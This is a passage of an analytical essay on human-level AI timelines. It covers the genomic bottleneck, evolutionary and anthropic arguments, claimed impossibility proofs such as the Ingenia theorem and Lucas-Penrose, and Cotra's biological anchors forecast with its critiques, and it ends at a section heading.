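It also leaves open how much a brain knows at birth. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than clever learning. A newborn foal, for instance, can stand within hours. Because the genome is so small, this wiring has to pass through what he called a genomic bottleneck, which keeps only rules that have been useful in many situations. He thought AI researchers rely too much on learning and should look for better starting structures. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) uses this idea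 to predict that species whose genomes can specify less of their wiring depend more on learning after birth.

Researchers have tested the bottleneck in artificial networks by using a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a much larger one, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes. Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. The large network could then perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. On complex tasks, the compressed version also helped the network learn new tasks.

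*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to a network that gains a new module for each harder task in a series. When the network learned its weights directly, the newest modules had more complicated connections than older ones. When a genome network generated the weights, all the modules had similarly simple connections. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) uses a different kind of compression, in which evolution selects a few rules for changing connections and learning sets the connections themselves.

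These experiments make it plausible that a small genome can produce useful innate behaviour. But the networks are small, and in the compression experiments ordinary training came first, so the genome network had a solution to copy. The experiments don't show how to find a good innate structure for general intelligence, or that AI needs one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most AI researchers once thought a network with random starting weights could never learn anything complicated. They were wrong, but Zador's weaker claim, that better starting structures would make learning much more efficient, may still be true, and would help explain why children need so few words.

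### What evolution's success shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have argued that engineers, who can plan, should therefore be able to do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of this argument.

In one argument, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would take at least 10³¹ FLOP/s, about ten billion times what a one-gigawatt data centre can do in 2026. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the long contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows how much computation this would save.

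The other version of the argument is only that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard. This assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Suppose intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. Anyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that people evolved might not be evidence of how hard it was.

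Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the disagreement. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Heads and tails start out equally likely. Heads guarantees a room from 1 to 10, while tails gives only a 1% chance of one, so heads becomes 100 times more likely.
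- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Tails starts out 100 times more likely, and your room number brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more people like us would exist if it evolved often. But this result holds almost regardless of the biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain of it, which many people find unacceptable.

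Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the selection effect hides only how hard the steps that led to us were, so evidence from other branches of life still counts. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows also evolved these abilities separately, and elephants have become about as clever as apes. Getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities therefore can't have taken extreme luck, unless the common ancestor already had some rare feature that made it possible.

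The timing of evolution is also informative. An evolutionary step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error and we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, even a lock that normally takes 100 hours will have taken perhaps 20 minutes, about the same as the other hard locks, and a similar amount of time will usually be left over.

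Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so human intelligence appeared after 80% of that period had passed. If it required *n* successive hard steps, then on a planet where all of them were completed before it became uninhabitable, the chance of completing them this early is 0.8ⁿ. That chance is 21% for seven steps but about 1% for 20, so a long series of lucky accidents is unlikely. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

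The evolution of human-level intelligence may still have required a few very hard steps, most of them probably early. Engineers can skip some of these, such as the origin of life, but it isn't clear that they can skip the origin of neurons if neurons have some subtle feature that artificial units lack. Flight is a doubtful guide to how hard intelligence is, because it evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has only one known example.

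Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not refute it. That seems fair, but the argument is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. A problem that took evolution hundreds of millions of years without unusual luck could take engineers ten years or two hundred, so the claim that they will solve it soon has to rest on evidence about engineering.

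### How much AI has taken from neuroscience

AI engineers have so far depended on biology, and the most basic idea in today's AI comes from neuroscience. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton describes two rival approaches in the last century. Most researchers based AI on logic, while a minority based it on the brain, where learning changes the strength of connections between neurons. The minority's approach won and is the basis of today's AI.

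Some later designs also came from biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small parts of the scene, and that other cells combine these responses. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with this structure in 1980, and it led to the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition in the 2010s. Reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats actions that earned a reward, came partly from experiments on animals.

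More recent advances draw much less on the brain. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains use the exact procedure that trains artificial networks. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and its "attention" has little in common with human attention. Since then, developers have improved their models mainly with more computing power, more data and better training.

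*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) traces how the two fields have diverged. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, writes that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. AI already helps with brain mapping. Human-level AI would have to wait for a discovery from neuroscience only if the discovery is necessary and developers can't reach it first through training and experiment.

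## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is out of reach

Some researchers argue that human-level AI is impossible, or so hard to find that nobody should expect it within any period worth planning for. This is a stronger claim than saying that the brain is hard to match. If any of these researchers is right, every forecast that gives a date is too early.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

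The most formal attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim to prove that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Their proof concerns tractability. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n². The table compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

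| Size of the problem (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

With the 2ⁿ method, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time.

For many problems, such as very large Sudoku puzzles, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would also provide a quick method for solving every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

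Van Rooij's group imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and has to find a program, no larger than a set size, that meets this standard:

chance of human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + margin

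The fraction is the success rate of guessing. If people might do 2 things out of a possible 10, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The required margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of their length. If the margin is 1/n², where n is the length in bits, it is a hundredth of a percentage point for situations of 100 bits.

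The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples, each made up of a string of bits and a one-bit answer. It also has a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size always gives the right answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer has to work out which. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions similar to P ≠ NP. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

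1. Suppose a fast method exists for Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

These steps would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for Dr Ingenia's task can exist.

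Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" in the next few decades. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like in loose tests but not in more rigorous ones. They also apply the result to single abilities such as language and perception. If engineers could quickly build each ability and quickly join them, they could quickly build the whole mind.

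### Which behaviour the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The journal that had published the theorem published his critique in 2026. Van Rooij's group describes Dr Ingenia's task using samples of human behaviour, but in the proof the samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in essence since the 1980s. A fast method for learning human behaviour could still exist.

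The difference matters because some sources are extremely hard to learn from. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a string that looks random, and is designed to stop anyone from working backwards from the result. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Photographs also have regularities, such as edges and surfaces, and convolutional networks learn well from them because their design suits these regularities. Guerzhoy says a valid proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and address the possibility that some learning method suits it.

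Van Rooij has stressed that the source in the proof is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows sources of gibberish that no person would write. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, but this doesn't show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. To match a person doing this, a machine has to encrypt the message when given the key, which computers already do. It doesn't have to guess the encrypted message without the key.

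Van Rooij's group also presents Dr Ingenia's task as easier than the one real engineers face, and concludes that the real task must be at least as hard. Dr Ingenia's task is easier in some ways, such as the perfect data and the low standard for success, but harder in that it requires one method that works for every source. Nobody has shown that the easier conditions make up for this requirement.

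### Whether children are a counterexample

Children learn to behave like people within a few years, which seems to show that the task is tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume human abilities must be possible in a realistic time with limited resources. Van Rooij's group partly answers the objection by noting that their theorem is compatible with this assumption, because it concerns the time needed to find a human-like program, not to run one.

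Human-level language has already evolved on Earth. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing beings with this ability is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event. However, as in the argument from evolution, an observation selection effect could hide how unlikely the event was, since only places where it happened would have beings able to ask about it.

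A defender of the theorem might reply that evolution had no target, whereas Dr Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists. This is a good reply about evolution, but children also have to match existing behaviour, since they learn the language and customs of whatever community they grow up in. They can presumably do this because they are born with brains suited to the task. If so, learning human behaviour is tractable from the right starting point, and the theorem can't show how long engineers will take to find one.

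Van Rooij's group has a stronger case when it objects to companies that call AGI inevitable. Nobody has proved that it is, and Guerzhoy agrees. But forecasters give probabilities, and they can think a method is likely to work without proof that it will.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if a system of axioms and rules is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and is one a machine could apply, there is a true statement it cannot prove. The statement amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, it would have proved something false.

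The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989, that people can therefore do something no computer can:

1. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning follows some program.
2. By Gödel's method, there is a true statement that this program cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. The mathematician's reasoning therefore doesn't follow that program, or any other.

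Writers still use the argument against AGI, including in *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025).

However, the mathematician can be sure of the statement only by knowing that the program is consistent. A program that captured all of a person's reasoning would be enormous, and nobody could tell by looking at it that it never contradicts itself. The mathematician can show only that if the program is consistent, the statement is true, and the program can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

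People aren't reliably consistent either. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that they contained a contradiction. Penrose's more elaborate 1994 argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the program. David Chalmers replied that it still assumes people can know their own reasoning is sound, and that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not people are computers.

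Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. A language model runs on hardware that follows exact rules, but like people, it can write things about mathematics that are wrong or contradictory.

### Quantum theories of the mind

If people can do something no computer can, their brains must contain a physical process that computers cannot reproduce. Penrose looked for one in quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, called a superposition, which becomes a single state when someone measures it. Penrose proposed that gravity causes this change and that no computer can calculate the result. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the process happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

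Contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and the brain is warm and wet. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds, according to *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort*. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

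Hameroff and his colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, and calculated a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds instead. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in how their reply handled temperature. In 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules, but it doesn't show that microtubules hold superpositions long enough to affect thought.

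Other quantum theories of the mind accept rapid decoherence. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his own theory depends on rapid decoherence and doesn't use the effects that make quantum computers work. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, accepts that, given Tegmark's figures, the brain's networks can't be quantum computers, but denies that decoherence alone makes the brain an ordinary classical system.

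Even if the brain were a quantum computer, ordinary computers could in principle calculate everything it could, though sometimes far more slowly. Engineers are also building quantum computers. Penrose's theory would put human thought beyond both kinds of machine only if the change from a superposition to a single state is uncomputable, and no experiment has shown that it is.

### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot capture

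Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a book in which they argued that AGI is mathematically impossible. They don't think the mind involves anything beyond physics. They argue that minds and their surroundings are complex systems, whose set of possibilities keeps changing, and that mathematics can describe such systems only partly. Since computers can run only mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can do everything a mind does.

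The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the average over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply one player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

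Machine learning depends on new data resembling the training data. If human life is non-ergodic, a system can do very well on past data and still fail on new data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no training data could be adequate.

This is a real problem for AI, but a system that isn't guaranteed to cope with change may still cope with it. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. As materialists, they need to explain why the brain, a physical system, can do this and no machine ever could.

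Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the necessary model. Simulating a brain exactly, for example, would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but developers who train networks don't attempt this. Landgrebe and Smith also discuss a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They correctly point out that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, but it doesn't rule that out either.

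They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one history, so it could not predict an open-ended world. But people can't predict such a world either, and a simulation that handled it as well as the person whose brain was simulated would be human-level AI.

### Finding new uses for things

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that only organisms can discover new uses for objects. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could write a complete list of its uses or deduce the next one from those already known. They think an algorithm can work only with possibilities its designers have defined, at least implicitly. An organism can go beyond these because it has needs of its own, starting with staying alive, and notices what might serve them.

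However, a program can find a new use without a complete list of uses, just as it can write a new sentence without a list of all possible sentences. Roli and his co-authors may be right that machines lack needs of their own, but human-level AI is defined by how well it does tasks, and people can supply the goals.

### Would the arguments have ruled out existing AI?

Guerzhoy checks the Ingenia Theorem by applying its proof to a different task. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. The same reasoning would then show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

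Language models provide a test closer to the theorem's subject. The text so far is the situation, and the next word is what a person did in it. If 100 out of 100,000 tokens would be natural continuations, random guessing would pick one of them 0.1% of the time, whereas current models nearly always pick one. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard across human behaviour as a whole. Nobody has measured that, but they include language among the abilities machines cannot approximate, and current models seem to beat the standard easily in language.

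In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith argued that AI cannot emulate dialogue, because speakers' intentions keep shifting. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text for five minutes with both a person and a language model. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. Landgrebe and Smith's argument seemed to rule out even this, though a five-minute chat is much shorter than a working relationship. They now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, but don't give a way to tell how much a partial model can do.

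Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since models handle long passages from users, most of which are new. They may mean new kinds of problem, and they are right that leaked answers have inflated some test scores. But leaked answers can't explain a proof of a previously unsolved conjecture. They also accept that flawed tests don't prove AGI impossible.

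Machines have also used objects in ways their designers did not expect. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and some learned to climb onto a box and ride it to their opponents' shelter. Roli and his co-authors could object that the designers had fixed the physics and the goal, but organisms don't choose the laws of physics either, and evolution gave them their basic needs.

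The Lucas–Penrose argument passes this test because it never ruled out computers doing much of what mathematicians do. A computer can check an ordinary proof step by step, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from finding one. A machine could prove every published theorem and still be unable to prove its own Gödel statement. Penrose's broader claim, that mathematical understanding is beyond any computer, is harder to reconcile with machines that solve research problems. The two are compatible if solving those problems doesn't require understanding, but then a machine without understanding could still do a mathematician's work.

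None of this shows that training will produce human-level AI. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, including some that seem to be about what computers can do in principle, depend on whether machines can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. The data and computing power needed for that have to be estimated rather than settled by proof.

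## Forecasting models that start from the brain

If current methods can produce human-level AI, the date depends on how much computation the training takes and when somebody can afford it. Since the 1980s, forecasters have made models that use a quantity taken from the brain as a guess at the computation needed, project how much computation developers will have each year, and look for the year when that will be enough.

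In these models, the brain's complexity affects only the amount of computation needed, so forecasters can work out how many years a mistake about the brain would add to a forecast.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known early forecast. He estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, then extended the trend in computer speeds and concluded that the largest computers would match a person by 2010. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines with human-level intelligence in about 2040.

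The 2010 date was accurate for hardware but too early for human-level AI. By 2008 IBM's Roadrunner had about ten times the computing power that Moravec thought a brain needed, but nobody knew how to program it to match human intelligence.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2019 and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. No $1,000 computer is that fast even in 2026, so his hardware date was too early, but many forecasters now find his 2029 date plausible. One reason is that AI developers spend billions of dollars on large computers instead of depending on cheap ones.

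Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power and data. In 2011 he repeated a forecast he had held for years, in which 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 was the average.

### Cotra's biological anchors

These early forecasts compared a brain with the computer needed to run an AI system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which had asked for Carlsmith's study of the brain, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Copies of such a model would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower standard than human-level AI, so her dates may be earlier.

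Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, or even what should count as its training. Cotra therefore used six biological anchors, each with its own answer:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes somewhat more computation than a brain does in growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
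| Genome | A network has as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animals' brains have done since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

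The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. In that case she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she multiplied it by ten because human designs seemed less efficient than evolved ones. A model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP in the time a person would take to process one second of experience should, by the standards of existing networks, have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in a brain. The training compute is then:

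FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

With a long horizon, an example lasts about a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds), and the model needs roughly one example for each parameter:

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP

The length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that answers customers' calls, this may be a few minutes at most, and for one that predicts the next word it is a fraction of a second. But some abilities, such as mastering a new profession, may show results only after months or years. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The short- and long-horizon anchors use the same assumptions about the brain but differ by a factor of ten million.

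For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds (about 32 years) that people take to reach their most productive age, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems need so much more experience than people. GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of training. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra reasoned that if this were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to anything below 10²⁷, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

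The genome anchor relies on the idea that evolution searched through small genomes rather than all possible brains. Its model needs only 750 million parameters, but each training example lasts for years. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a compact network. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so on similar assumptions a system that learns new video games as well as people should have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build one.

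Her sum for evolution assumes that the typical ancestor was tiny, with about as much computing power as a nematode worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵. She thought engineers could probably succeed with less computation than this. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than she attributes to one second of evolution, yet it learned far more than an early jellyfish could.

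### From FLOP to a date

To find when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

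Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used around 10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor requires an increase by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. At 2.5-fold a year this takes:

log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 29 years

That gives 2049. This simple sum ignores the limits on each trend and the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025, but it comes close to her full model's median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

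She also published versions with more conservative and more aggressive assumptions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. The conservative version's median is 2090. Reasonable people using the same model could therefore disagree by decades.

### Objections from Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

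Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that biology can't provide a useful estimate. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and he thought the same was true of computation. In his view, how much computation AI needs depends on what its designers know, and new ideas can change that amount enormously.

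Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that new ideas reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. *Bio Anchors*, a copy of a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, includes a challenge based on the board game Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered in 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. This seems very unlikely, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. Yudkowsky expected ideas of this importance to keep arriving, and therefore expected human-level AI well before 2050.

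Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the criticisms he had heard of it but values it for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a crude approach, so if it would work by a certain year, a cleverer approach might work sooner. On this reading, 2050 is closer to a latest plausible date than a best guess, and Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect an earlier date. But readers who took the published median as a best guess, which is how Cotra presented it, would still have been misled if Yudkowsky was right.

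The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that the model's conclusion came mostly from assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any amount of it, even evolution's total. Cotra did limit how far the price could fall, but at her rate it would take 50 years to reach that limit. He also noted that her forecast of algorithmic progress, the part she said she had spent the least time on, rested mainly on one study of image recognition.

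### How the inputs turned out

It is too early to judge Cotra's date, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, checked her inputs in February 2026 using John Crox's analysis of Epoch AI's data.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

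The expected growth in computation, 2.8, is implied by the other two expected figures. Alexander's expected total of 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 used above, perhaps because Cotra expected especially fast growth before 2025. Effective compute grew much faster than she expected by either figure, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

The study she relied on found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers had been working directly on that test, whereas nobody could yet work directly on training a transformative model. The adjustment was reasonable but made the forecast less accurate. Even the original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was too slow. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to researchers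 having already found most of the easy improvements in basic image recognition, while the largest language models still had plenty of room to improve.

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. With the same estimate of the brain, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2041 if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, and 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had suspected this in 2022. He thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and criticised her for using single values for uncertain growth rates. His version of the model had a median of 2036. Cotra also moved her median to about 2040 that year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures for prices, spending and algorithms with those of experienced forecasters in a tournament. Much of the difference in the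 resulting dates came from how fast each side expected computing to get cheaper.

### Whether faster growth rescues the method

Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was mostly sound and that one bad input made the result wrong. Some readers think this is too generous. One replied that averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is reliable, and that including the computation done by nematodes suggested it wasn't. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. This shows that including the nematodes had little effect on the forecast, but not that the middle anchor is right, since no system has yet been trained with that much effective compute.

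The same critic argued that recent progress didn't come mainly from larger training runs. According to outside estimates, GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations of GPT had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before answering. The critic sees this as the kind of new idea Yudkowsky had predicted. Another reader replied that longer reasoning gives a limited boost, because it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. Alexander doesn't think the change was big enough to count as a new paradigm. Either way, a model based only on training compute would not have predicted the change.

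Yudkowsky's strongest criticism is about how people use the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sees his own forecasts as building on Cotra's, recalls putting the values he found most plausible into her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked what the anchors contribute if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050 depending on someone's intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions. The model is useful in that way because people who use it have to say which quantity they disagree about. A match between its output and the user's expectations is much weaker evidence in its favor.

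Training runs have also begun to test the lifetime anchor, which requires the least computation. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of 10⁹ seconds. Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 such lifetimes. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor after all her adjustments. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so matching the brain's lifetime computation is not enough with current methods, unless Carlsmith's figure is far too low.

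It is too soon to choose among the other anchors. Alexander says the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and have not yet become transformative, but he seems to conflate two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks that a finished system can do, while Cotra's measure the length of the examples it needs in training. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which takes a fraction of a second, yet some can now finish tasks that take people hours. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, which is some evidence for the anchors that require less training compute.

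### Davidson's model and its update

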